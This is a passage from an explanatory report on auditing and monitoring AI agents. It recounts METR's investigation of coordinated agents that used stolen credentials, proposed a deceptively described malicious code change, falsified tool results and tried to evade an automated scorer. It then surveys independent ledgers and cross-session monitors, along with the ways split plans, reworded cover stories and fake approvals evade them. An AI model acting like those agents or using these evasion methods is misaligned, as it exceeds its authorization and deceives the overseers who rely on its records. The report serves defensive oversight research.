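|---|---|---|
| 29 to 31 July | About 80, then about 285 | Too uncertain about the data for confident conclusions |
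| 5 and 6 August | About 285 | Main types of message mapped, but unsure how sophisticated the coordination was |
| 15 and 16 August | About 1,300 | Large projects traced across agents, and altered transcripts discovered |

The investigators made some basic mistakes early on, such as taking "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects. They learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. At first, they were also unsure whether each name on the board always belonged to the same agent. In an article in The Indian Express, the METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said that their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days, and that they understood the agents' complex organization only on the last day.

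The test with random messages starts from the board, so it can't measure activity that never led to a message. The agents also communicated in other places, which METR believes carried a small minority of the relevant traffic. Many transcripts had gaps, partly because the agents' machines had been reset. METR estimates it had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board.

The sessions were also hard to put in order, because the transcripts gave no times for individual actions. Without times, an investigator can't tell whether an agent acted before or after another agent posted an instruction. METR looked for moments when an agent happened to see a clock, and estimated the times in between. When it tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours.

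### Six days, $400,000 and some credulous readers

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Three people could not read them in six days, so the investigators had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. This used roughly $400,000 of free API credits from OpenAI, or about $300 per transcript. The agents read the full set twelve times, each time looking for a different kind of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents. They wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check.

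The readers made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous" and often swayed by the reasoning of the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reader's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other agents on the board had approved the change.

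METR did not think that either reader had plainly lied, but it called the first account substantially misleading. The account was a half-truth of the kind discussed above, this time in a summary written for the investigators. Another reason for caution was that GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, as the model behind about 5% of the agents. METR noticed no deliberate deception by its readers but could not rule it out. It also says that without AI help, an investigation of this size would have been impossible in the time available.

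OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, six of them similar to questions in an earlier METR post and one added at OpenAI's request. The investigation did not cover the compromise of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation covered only a small part of the events and "arguably not even the most important parts". METR considered OpenAI forthcoming and said that, except where it noted otherwise, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

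### Open reasoning and altered records

In about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, agents had deliberately falsified parts of the tool results. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not exclude subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, since OpenAI supplied the transcripts. The two reports may be describing different logs, but neither explains the difference. A log of a plan that relied only on splitting would not contain false entries like these.

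The attackers' actions fitted two explanations of their purpose, and their visible reasoning gave investigators some evidence for choosing between them. Hugging Face concluded from its logs that the intruder wanted to steal the test solutions. METR, which could read the agents' reasoning, thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. AI readers examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and classified about 60% as mainly interested in the scorer and about 30% as mainly interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. METR had no time to check these labels carefully and says the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

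The agents often openly acknowledged breaking the rules. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," referring to Hugging Face's infrastructure. METR found only rare and weak signs of reasoning about how to deceive people, and most of the concealment was aimed at the automated scorer. Many individual actions were also plainly suspicious. OpenAI later ran its automatic reviewer, which judges an agent's riskier tool calls before they go ahead, on some of the attack transcripts. In preliminary tests, the reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript.

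A monitor reading one session at a time could therefore have flagged a problem. The investigators needed the joined records to establish how many agents took part and which ones were giving orders. Noticing anything wrong would have been much harder if the agents had used only ordinary actions and kept the plan out of their reasoning. Neither case shows whether investigators could have found such a plan.

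## The case for a second, independent record

METR found falsified tool results in some of the transcripts OpenAI supplied, while OpenAI reported no effect on the logs its monitors see. An independent copy of those results, stored where the agents couldn't reach it, would have helped settle whether the monitors' logs were affected. Some researchers think every deployed agent needs such a copy. They argue that before anyone looks for patterns in a log, a *second writer*, a party outside both the agent and its harness, must have recorded the same actions.

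*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) argues for an independent record because the fault or attack that makes an agent misbehave can also corrupt the trace the agent writes, and an operator with something to hide can rewrite the trace later. Figuera compares the second writer to a notary or court reporter, who is present at an event but independent of the people involved. *Auditing Standard No. 15*, from the PCAOB, the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies, similarly treats evidence from a knowledgeable independent source as generally more reliable than evidence from inside the company alone.

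Most of the experimental evidence for this view comes from Dai and colleagues. They call a record *hearsay* if only its own writer vouches for it, and they conclude that a record needs a second writer to count as evidence, and that a better reader is no substitute.

### What readers can tell from one log

Dai and colleagues examined sixteen agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing of the kind, and the other three kept an append-only log that the framework itself writes, in one case with a checksum. A language model scored the frameworks and had to quote the file and line behind each verdict. A model from another vendor also found that none qualified. The audit covered only software with public source code, so it left out products such as Claude Code.

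A hash chain would not have been enough. The researchers added one to aider, a harness for coding agents, and then made aider write false logs. In 14 runs aider left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence in which the model supposedly reported that every test had passed. The chain verified on all 28 runs because it protects whatever the harness writes, including false entries.

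A log without a second writer can still be useful. Three AI models read 140 logs from five harnesses, each of which ran fourteen coding tasks twice. The models correctly named the fault the agent had been working on in 74 to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they saw only the final code. But they overrated their evidence, classifying 87 to 96% of the passages they quoted as resting on something other than the agent's own words, while a mechanical check put the share at 41 to 69%.

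The readers were much worse at noticing changes. For 115 of the logs, the researchers made a copy with one entry removed, rewritten or invented. They refined their method until a model shown both versions side by side picked the altered one only 57.5% of the time, close to chance. Each reader then judged one copy at a time. Twenty people did the same task. Three of them judged each copy, and the majority decided.

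| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Clean logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations, but only because it flagged so many logs. If one log in ten were altered, fewer than one in five of its alerts would be correct.

Omissions are especially hard to notice. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 directly whether aider's logs were faithful, it rejected all 14 logs that contained the invented sentence, which reported a test run that appeared nowhere else in the log. It rejected 7 of the 14 logs that were missing a reply, but it also rejected 5 of 13 honest logs, so it could hardly tell those two groups apart.

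### Comparing the log with a ledger

Every harness has to call the model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues collect their second record at these two points. A proxy, a program that relays traffic, records every request to the model and every reply. Another program records the processes that start, the files that change and, in later tests, whether each process succeeded or failed. Together these records form a *ledger* that the harness cannot write to. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, distinguishes logging code built into an agent from interception at its boundary, and the ledger uses interception.

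A script then compares the log and the ledger in both directions. It tests occurrence by looking for each log entry in the ledger, and an entry with no counterpart there was invented or rewritten. It tests completeness by looking for each ledger event in the log, and an event with no entry there was omitted. Auditors of company accounts test completeness the same way when they trace a third party's confirmation into the books.

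The comparison found all 28 falsehoods in the aider test. The researchers then tried it on new logs, reading each without its unaltered original, as an auditor would have to.

| Alteration found | Held-out logs, agent on DeepSeek V4 Pro | New logs, agent on GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Invented entries | 38 of 43 | 19 of 19 |
| Rewritten entries | 28 of 28 | 16 of 17 |
| Removed entries | 43 of 44 | 29 of 30 |
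| All | 109 of 115 | 64 of 66 |

False alarms are harder to judge in the held-out test. Harnesses write some text that never passes through the proxy, such as the output of a run's last tool call, so the script needs a list of exemptions. It flagged 37 of the 115 clean logs for inventions or rewrites when it used only the exemptions named in advance, but only one after the researchers read the logs and added more exemptions.

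The GPT-5.5 test avoids this problem because the researchers fixed every rule before the runs began. The script flagged none of the 84 clean logs for inventions or rewrites, though with a sample that size the true false-positive rate could still be around 4%. The rules were strict enough to catch mismatches, since the script flagged all 199 clean logs that the researchers deliberately compared with the ledgers of other runs.

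They also gave a model the rules and asked it to invent entries that would pass. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the same run succeeded, because the script checked only whether somebody had said the sentence, not how often. A one-line fix stopped all 50 attempts in a second round, though it also flagged 2 of 21 clean logs from one harness.

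A harness can also pass false information to the model itself. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed test result to a pass before either the model or the log received it. The proxy recorded the altered result because that was what the model received, so an auditor relying only on a copy of the model's traffic would miss the change. The operating system's record of the failed process revealed the change in all 11 runs where it occurred, with no false alarms in 14 runs without tampering.

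The ledger omits the last tool output if the harness never sends it to the model, which is why the script missed one of the rewrites. The operator who runs the ledger could also falsify it. To check for this, the researchers retrieved the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every copy matched the ledger exactly. All these tests used coding tasks lasting at most seven minutes.

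### Missing tool calls in SWE-agent's logs

The ledger also revealed gaps that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends several in one reply, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call. It logs neither the reply nor the rejection, so the log looks like an ordinary sequence of calls and results.

In the GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent's logs omitted 37 (9%) of the 412 tool calls that the model sent it. The missing calls came from 19 of the 28 runs. Of these calls, 21 had arrived together with others, 14 contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects, and Dai and colleagues could not explain the other two. At least 35 were therefore refused and had no effect on the computer. They could still matter to an auditor, because an attempted action may be evidence of what the agent was trying to do.

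Such gaps were uncommon in the other harnesses. Among 365 unaltered logs, the researchers found 33 with errors that would mislead a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent. A second, independent record is useful even if most logs are accurate, because a reader who has only the log can't tell which ones are wrong.

### Four deliveries and three log entries

Zhao works out which conclusions a second record permits, using the example of the invented law firm whose document agent sends emails. The firm states that "a person approves every external email", which is too vague to check. Zhao replaces this with the narrower claim that, in March 2026, a signed-in person approved a grant naming the recipient and the attachment before the agent sent any email with an attachment outside the firm.

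Three parties write the relevant records. The agent keeps its own log, the firm's authorization server logs the grants, and the mail gateway logs each delivery with a hash that it computes itself from the attachment. The table shows what an auditor can conclude from different evidence.

| Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, because settings don't show which emails the agent sent |
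| For the 4 March email, the agent log, grant log and gateway log agree on the recipient and attachment | This email complies, but the auditor must still check the others |
| For a 6 March email to a journalist, the agent log holds a confirmation from its chat window, the gateway shows delivery, and a complete grant log has no matching grant | The claim about March is contradicted |
| For another email, the agent log names no grant, and the firm has lost the grant log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
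| The gateway shows four emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the signed agent log has only three | Undecidable for the fourth email |

The email of 6 March alone is enough to contradict the claim. To rate the claim "supported", the auditor would need a complete gateway log and a matching grant for every delivery in March.

The agent log's signatures and hash chain are valid, so without the gateway's record the auditor would have no sign that the fourth email was missing from it. But the gateway's record doesn't show who sent the email. The agent may have bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. If the gateway also recorded which program had connected to it, the auditor might be able to tell which of these happened.

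Two of Zhao's corollaries make the argument general. Corollary 1, on coverage, starts with a world w in which the claim is true. Let w⁺ be the same world with one more email that breaks the policy and that the agent's log omits. If no independent record would register the extra email, the auditor reads the same records in both worlds:

R(w) = R(w⁺)

The claim is true in w and false in w⁺, so by the lemma on identical records, a sound rule must return "undecidable" in both. An auditor can therefore reach "supported" only with independent evidence that would change if the agent took an unlogged action that broke the policy.

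Corollary 3 applies this to tamper-evident logs. The omitted email changes none of the entries in the agent's log, so the signatures, the hash chain, and the checkpoint held by an outside witness also stay the same. Every check that passes in w therefore passes in w⁺. Better protection of the same log cannot solve the problem, because it covers only the actions that were logged.

The conditions in these results are necessary for an auditor but not sufficient. Every external email must also pass through the gateway. Dai and colleagues enforced a similar condition in the GPT-5.5 runs by closing every network route except the one through their proxy, and no other outside connection succeeded. Their tests also cover invented entries, which Zhao's model excludes by assumption.

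### Who could keep the second record

The law firm runs its own mail gateway, so an outsider who distrusts the firm may distrust the gateway's log too. Figuera proposes a design, called Sello, in which the services that agents use keep the record. A service that receives a call from an agent signs a receipt with its own key, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and posts it to a public log. The company hosting the agent can't forge the receipt because it doesn't have the service's key. In Figuera's benchmark, making a receipt took only about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time.

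Adoption is a bigger obstacle, because services have little reason to issue receipts. In May 2026 Figuera put the number doing so at zero. An action that involves no outside service produces no receipt. A service could also collude with the operator to issue false receipts, and the public log could return only some of an owner's receipts. If it returned ten of twenty, all ten would verify, and the owner would have no sign that any were missing.

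A second writer can also lose records by accident. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) tested a ledger that worked perfectly when programs wrote to it in turn. It silently lost 9.66% of the records when two programs wrote at once, and 31.32% when eight did. Making the programs wait for one another stopped the losses, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. An incomplete ledger can make a true log entry look invented, and it can miss the same action that the harness missed. Auditors therefore also need to test whether the second record is complete.

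The record's reliability also depends on how it reaches the auditor. The PCAOB's *AS 1105* directs auditors to evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and then passed on to them. A bank statement that the operator supplies as a spreadsheet is weaker evidence than one the auditor gets directly from the bank.

### Nine payments that the bank confirms

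All of these methods depend on disagreement between records, and the purchasing agent's nine payments of 4,900 produce none. The harness's log and the bank's statement are both accurate, and every entry in each has a match in the other. A reader who takes this agreement as a sign that nothing is wrong will become more confident in the wrong conclusion.

Dai and colleagues did not test split plans, whose logs are accurate. Each log that their script was supposed to flag differed from what had happened. They did find that more records don't automatically produce better judgments. When the AI readers received the ledger along with the original logs, the share of runs in which they named the fault changed by about two percentage points or less. Most of what they quoted from the ledger was the agent's own words, and a ledger can prove that an agent said something without proving that it was true.

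The second record lets an auditor add up all the payments. Suppose the harness had logged only one of the nine. An auditor who totaled the log by supplier would get 4,900, which is under the limit, and would move on. The bank's statement would show the other eight payments and bring the total to 44,100. Omissions are particularly damaging to this analysis because each step of a split plan is small, and losing a few can bring the total below the level that would attract attention.

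An incomplete log can prove that an agent's spending exceeded a limit, but it can't prove that spending stayed below the limit, because some of it may be unrecorded. Investigators therefore need a second record to rule out a problem with the combined effect of an agent's steps, even though they can often find one from the first log alone.

How much a second record helps also depends on what it contains. If the agent pays nine suppliers with one owner, the bank's records may show that all the money went to the same account, even though the harness logged nine different names. Sello's receipts contain less, because they identify each call's input and output only by hash unless the service adds more. Nine receipts would prove that the agent made nine calls, but the auditor would have to take the amounts from the agent's log and check them against the hashes.

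A plan can also be split across services. An agent might copy customer records from a file server, send them through a mail gateway and pay the recipient through a bank. Each service would hold an accurate record of one ordinary action and have no reason to report it. With Sello, the owner could collect the receipts from all three, but would have to search for them by the agent's authorization token. If every session had its own token, the owner would first need to know which sessions to look at together.

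## The case for judging sessions together

An auditor who has complete and accurate records of every session still has to decide which sessions belong together. This is easy for the purchasing agent, because each log entry includes the supplier's name and the company can sort by it. It is harder for a model provider, because the accounts behind a split plan may have nothing obvious in common. Investigators connected the GTG-1002 sessions only after the campaign was under way. Several research groups have therefore built monitors for *cross-session analysis*, which means judging records from several sessions together. They argue that a monitor limited to one session can't detect harm that results only from many sessions combined.

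### The limit on single-session monitors

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, state the claim formally for a harmful goal h that a user divides into requests q₁ to qₖ:

q₁ ∪ q₂ ∪ … ∪ qₖ ⊨ h, but qᵢ ⊭ h for every i

The symbol ⊨ can be read as "is enough to accomplish". All the requests together accomplish the goal, and no single request does.

This doesn't yet mean that a single-session monitor must fail, since a request can look odd without accomplishing anything. Hu and Wang (2026), in *When Local Monitors Miss Compositional Harm*, prove how much a monitor can gain from such oddities. They compare the steps of harmful plans with the steps of ordinary work, both as they appear to the monitor. The *total variation distance* (TV) between the two is the largest difference in how often any given set of observations occurs in one and in the other.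 For a monitor that sees one step at a time:

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

A monitor flags a set of possible observations. Its recall is how often harmful plans produce an observation in that set, and its false-positive rate is how often ordinary work does. The difference between the two rates therefore can't exceed the largest such difference for any set.

Suppose 4% of a company's ordinary payments fall just under the approval limit, compared with 10% of the payments in split harmful plans, and no other test of a single payment separates the two kinds better. The total variation distance (TV) between them is then 0.06. A monitor that reads payments one at a time and flags 1% of the ordinary ones can catch at most 7% of the harmful ones. A more capable model couldn't exceed that limit, because a single payment doesn't contain the information needed to do so.

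The bound matters only when the steps resemble ordinary work. Hu and Wang tested a trained detector on AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents that read untrusted text. They measured its *AUC*, the probability that it ranks a random harmful case above a random harmless one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The detector scored 0.82 to 0.84 on plans that were just split into steps, and fell to about 0.5 only when each step also looked ordinary.

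The detector stayed at 0.5 when it was shown all the fragments as one long text. A monitor that scored whether the fragments could fit together into a single object reached 1.0. Detecting such plans therefore requires joining the records, but that may not be enough. Hu and Wang's main tests used programs in three fragments, all within one run, so they provide little evidence about plans that take weeks.

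Monitors can do well when all the steps are in one fairly short transcript. Pramod and colleagues report an AUC of 0.95 for monitors that judged the agent's actions in transcripts built from three to thirteen requests. The same monitors were poor at flagging the harm at the right moment, between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the plan. When the steps are spread across sessions, a monitor first has to find those few requests among everyone else's.

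### Thirty prompts per user

The simplest way to group sessions is by user. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) first tried a rolling window, in which a model reads up to about a hundred of a user's most recent prompts. This worked when roughly half the prompts were harmful. When harmless prompts were the majority, they pushed the harmful ones out of the window.

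The researchers replaced the window with a buffer that keeps the user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old they are. One model scores each prompt for suspicion, and a second model reads the 30 prompts in the buffer together. In tests on simulated users with 10 to 400 prompts each, this raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 when the second model was Llama-3-70B. With a much smaller model trained on similar attacks, the AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The false-positive rate still rose considerably when a large share of the prompts were harmless.

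The buffer also depends on the provider being able to trace all of a person's prompts to that person. Someone with five accounts has five buffers, and each may hold too little to justify a flag.

### Clustering live traffic

Grouping sessions by content avoids this assumption. *Clio* (2024), Anthropic's system for studying how people use its models, turns a short description of each conversation into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then sorts the embeddings into clusters. Clio was built to survey past use, and a monitor that has to approve or block each new request would be too slow if it repeated the whole sort every time.

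*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead keeps a running set of clusters. The monitor handles each new request in five steps.

1. An ordinary single-session monitor gives the request, with its context so far, a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the same text into a vector.
3. The system compares the vector with the center of each existing cluster. If the closest center is similar enough, the request joins that cluster and shifts its center slightly. Otherwise the request starts a new cluster.
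4. The cluster stores the request and its score, leaving out exact duplicates.
5. If the request is suspicious by itself, or the cluster has gathered enough suspicion from several sessions, a second model reviews the evidence and allows or refuses the request. All other requests go ahead.

The system adds up a cluster's k highest scores and compares the sum with a threshold to decide whether the cluster is suspicious enough to send to the second model. It also requires k earlier entries above a minimum score. Suppose k is 3, the minimum is 0.4 and the threshold is 1.5. A cluster whose top scores are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5 goes to the second model, although none of the three sessions would have caused much concern alone.

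The second model receives a summary of the cluster and its most suspicious entries, each with its score, a session identifier and truncated text. Its instructions are to decide first whether the evidence comes from one session or several, to give more weight to evidence that recurs across sessions, to treat the scores as hints, and never to follow instructions inside the text it reviews.

The computation needed to route a request is roughly proportional to the number of clusters times the length of the vectors, plus a little for sorting the matches. Comparing the request with every earlier transcript would take computation proportional to the number of transcripts, and rebuilding all the clusters would take computation proportional to the square of that number. With a million stored transcripts and 2,000 clusters, for example, the system makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second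 model's review takes much more computation, but only a few requests reach it. For about 99% of requests, the delay stayed close to that of the single-session monitor.

Brown and colleagues tested the system on cyberattack exercises split across accounts and hidden in harmless traffic from coding and web agents. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini. They counted a campaign as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests, and a harmless conversation as a false positive if it contained a refusal.

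| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful | Single-session | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times the harmful | Clustering, several settings | 81.1 to 87.2% | 2.35 to 3.09% |
| 100 times the harmful | Single-session | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times the harmful | Single-session, looser setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |
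| 100 times the harmful | Clustering, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |

Clustering did better at both traffic levels. At the higher level, it caught 85% of campaigns with fewer than half the false positives of the single-session monitor. Results are harder to compare across traffic levels because the false-positive rates also differ. The single-session monitor's drop from 75% to 55% probably reflects the stricter setting, since it reads each conversation separately and shouldn't be affected by how many others there are. Extra traffic does hurt clustering, which had to refuse around 3% of harmless conversations at the lower level and 4.3% at the higher one to catch about 85% of campaigns.

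Even these false-positive rates would be a burden in practice. One test stream had 272 harmful conversations among 27,200 harmless ones. A rate of 1.47% would mean refusing about 400 of the harmless conversations, and a rate of 4.30% would mean refusing about 1,170. A real provider could have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

Clustering also caught campaigns sooner. At the higher traffic level, its time to detection was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for a single-session monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. Part of this gain comes from clustering's higher recall, because a missed campaign is counted at its full length. The difference still matters to a defender because the last steps of an attack usually do the most damage.

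Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor while able to see all its scores and clusters. They found two main faults. Parts of one campaign that used different wording could end up in neighboring clusters, which delayed the review, and ambiguous entries could stay in a cluster too long and cause false alarms. The final version compares each request with a set of related clusters and shows the second model only the most suspicious entries. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, because people reused variants of the same text across sessions and accounts.

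The second model is a weak point because it reads text that attackers wrote. Some of the testers' sessions contained fake approvals and fake monitor results meant to influence it. The monitor flagged 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%.

Brown and colleagues say that their monitor doesn't solve the problem. It works when the parts of a campaign leave repeated, related evidence and there isn't too much harmless traffic, but a determined attacker can still complete part of a task. The design also depends on the single-session scores. A cluster reaches the second model only after some of its entries have looked at least mildly suspicious, and it won't if every session scores close to zero, because the sum will then be close to zero too.

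### A list of components for each user

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) try to do without suspicion scores. They argue that a harmless-looking item may become significant only when the same user obtains another item weeks later, so a monitor that scores items as they arrive scores them too early. Their detector, also called Magnet, records what the agent has produced for each user and checks over time whether the items combine into something harmful.

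Experts first write a list of harms and break each one into the components it requires. After each session, a model reads the agent's outputs, but not the user's requests, and answers yes or no for every component. The answers form a vector of ones and zeros. Magnet combines a user's vectors with the logical operation OR, so a component counts as obtained if it appears in any session:

V = v₁ OR v₂ OR … OR vₙ

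The detector flags the user when V contains a chosen share of the components of any harm on the list.

Suppose an office wants to detect plans for surprise parties. It lists four components: a guest list, a room booking, a cake order and an invitation. Its detector flags anyone who has three of them.

| Session | What the agent produced | Session vector | Inventory so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A guest list | 1000 | 1000 |
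| 2 | A tax calculation | 0000 | 1000 |
| 3 | A cake order | 0010 | 1010 |
| 4 | The same cake order again | 0010 | 1010 |
| 5 | A room booking | 0100 | 1110 |

The inventory reaches three components in session 5, and the detector flags the user. The tax calculation and the repeated order changed nothing, and a year between sessions wouldn't have mattered either. A reviewer can also see why the user was flagged, because the inventory lists the three components, which are easier to check than a score of 0.83.

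Isak and Dressman compared three detectors, all using Gemini 3.5 Flash, on 336 scenarios. The first judged each session separately. The second cut the user's history to the 20 messages most similar to the listed harms and judged those together. The third was Magnet. The harmless scenarios came from public chatbot conversations and from attacks that had failed to produce enough of the components.

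| Detector | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 44.6% | 96.2% | 61.0% |
| Compressed history | 72.0% | 94.5% | 81.8% |
| Magnet's inventory | 75.0% | about 95% | 84.0% |

Isak and Dressman don't state Magnet's precision, but it can be calculated from its recall and F1 score. All the percentages fit an even split into 168 harmful and 168 harmless scenarios. On that split, judging sessions separately would have caught 75 attacks with 3 false alarms, the compressed history 121 with 7, and the inventory 126 with 6. Both ways of joining sessions caught about 50 more attacks than judging them separately, which is good evidence for joining them. The difference of five attacks between the two methods is only weak evidence for preferring the inventory.

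Isak and Dressman also tested whether other material in a user's history weakens the detectors. They write in their introduction that harmless sessions make the compressed history less accurate, but report in their results section that all the detectors were "relatively invariant" to these sessions. The results section is the better guide because it describes the measurements.

In another test, they copied one session of an attack many times to see whether the copies would crowd out the rest of the compressed history. They measured recall on 100 attacks.

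| Copies of the session | Compressed history | Inventory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59% | 73% |
| 5 | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 64% | 65% |
| 15 | 71% | 62% |
| 20 | 44% | 66% |
| 25 | 43% | 66% |

These results are noisy. The inventory's recall varied between 62% and 73%, even though copies can't change the result of an OR. The compressed history did better with 15 copies than with one. Its drop at 20 copies is larger than the inventory's fluctuations and makes sense, since the history holds only 20 messages. A simple check for duplicates, like the clustering monitor's, might prevent that drop.

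Magnet's permanent memory has a drawback that the experiments don't measure. If the model wrongly records that a user has a component, the mistake stays in the inventory. Suppose that each harmless session has a 1% chance of wrongly adding each of four components, independently, and the detector flags users with at least three. It would flag about 2% of harmless users after 20 sessions, and about 91% after 200. The test with harmless sessions mixed them into attacks, so it doesn't show how often the detector would flag innocent people who use an agent every day. Letting old components expire would reduce the problem, but the detector could then miss plans carried out slowly.

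The experiments covered only two kinds of harm, phishing and an incendiary device. Magnet can't find a harm that nobody has listed. Isak and Dressman also assume that each attacker uses a single account. They suggest linking accounts through things that are harder to get in large numbers, such as payment methods or devices, but they didn't test this.

### Giving one model the whole log

Some models can now read a million tokens at once, so an auditor might give one of them the entire log. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tests this approach with a benchmark called CSTM-Bench. It has two sets of 54 scenarios, each describing an agent with a written policy, such as a customer-support assistant that must never share credentials. In each set, 26 scenarios contain an attack spread over several sessions, 14 contain only ordinary work, and 14 contain harmless work that resembles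 an attack, such as a long series of routine approvals followed by one more request. The harder set has the same scenarios, but many of the attack sessions are reworded to look less suspicious when read alone.

Three readers, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged the users' messages. The first read each session separately and flagged a scenario if any session looked wrong. The second read the full log in order. The third read only a small memory of the messages most unusual for that agent.

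| Reader | Attacks caught, easier set | Attacks caught, harder set | False alarms, ordinary work | False alarms, look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Small memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The full-log reader caught 10 fewer attacks on the harder set, a 43% drop. The longest log filled less than 15% of the model's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain the drop. In six of the 13 attacks it missed, the session-by-session reader found at least one bad session, but the full-log reader judged the scenario harmless even though its log included that session. Azarafrooz attributes this to dilution. The model has to give a single verdict on a log of 20 to 40 sessions, and because most of them resemble authorized work, the log looks routine with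 a few anomalies.

Neither reader caught the other seven scenarios, in which the reworded messages presented each step as approved work, such as a scheduled test or a compliance exercise. The model accepted that explanation whether it read the sessions separately or together, so more context doesn't help much when all of it repeats the same cover story.

The full-log reader did catch five of the 12 attacks that the session-by-session reader missed on the harder set. In those five, the same accounts, tools or files kept reappearing, so the sessions could still be linked after the rewording. Azarafrooz's text gives the number of attacks with no individually suspicious session left as 14 in one place and 12 in another, but the table of results supports 12.

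### How the small memory chooses messages

The memory needs a way to recognize unusual messages without knowing what an attack looks like. For each agent, a model reads the policy and writes examples of requests that comply with it. The system embeds these examples and calculates their average μ and a matrix Σ that describes how they spread around it. It then gives each new message, with embedding x, a surprise score:

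s(x) = ½ (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

The score rises with a message's distance from the examples. Dividing by the spread reduces the effect of differences in directions where the examples vary a lot. A message enters the memory if its score exceeds a threshold based on the examples, and its weight is its score minus the threshold.

The memory has 50 slots. When it overflows, the system merges two slots that are close together relative to their combined weight, and the reader sees only the heavier slot's text. The reader receives the surviving messages in order of weight, so it can't easily tell which came first. Azarafrooz notes that the results don't show whether the memory would have exposed an attack before the damage was done.

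None of the attack scenarios has more than 40 messages, so the memory never reached its limit of 50 in any of them, and the merging rule was never applied. The limit therefore can't have helped by forcing the model to concentrate on the important messages. Any benefit must have come from leaving out unsurprising messages, from the new order, or from the prompt, which was different for the reader of the small memory. Azarafrooz lists the effect of the prompt as an open question. It is also unknown how the memory would perform on a log of 10,000 messages, which would require constant merging.

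The sample is also small. The reader using the memory caught 19 of 26 attacks, which is compatible with a true recall of 54% to 86%. The reader using the full log caught 13 of 26, which is compatible with 32% to 68%. Since both readers judged the same attacks, comparing them attack by attack is more informative. On the harder set, the memory reader caught seven attacks that the full-log reader missed, and the full-log reader caught one that the memory reader missed. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time.

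Claude models did all the judging and the rewording, and Azarafrooz didn't tune any prompts. Another company's model might not accept the same cover stories. Azarafrooz presents the figures as directional and makes no claim about detection rates in real traffic.

The compressed history in Isak and Dressman's experiments uses much the same idea, but its 20 messages are ranked by similarity to listed harms instead of distance from permitted work. Both papers found that a model reading a selection caught more than a model judging sessions separately, although on CSTM-Bench this was true only of the harder set.

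### What each design needs in advance

The methods in the three papers are better compared by what each needs in order to group the right sessions than by recall. The recall figures can't be ranked because the papers use different attacks, harmless traffic and definitions of a false positive.

| Design | Joins sessions that | Needs in advance | Would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live clustering | Have similar content, across all accounts | A good measure of similarity and a monitor that finds the parts at least mildly suspicious | Plans whose steps differ in subject or look entirely ordinary |
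| Inventory | Belong to one user | A reliable identity for each user and a list of harms with their components | Unlisted harms, and plans spread over several accounts |
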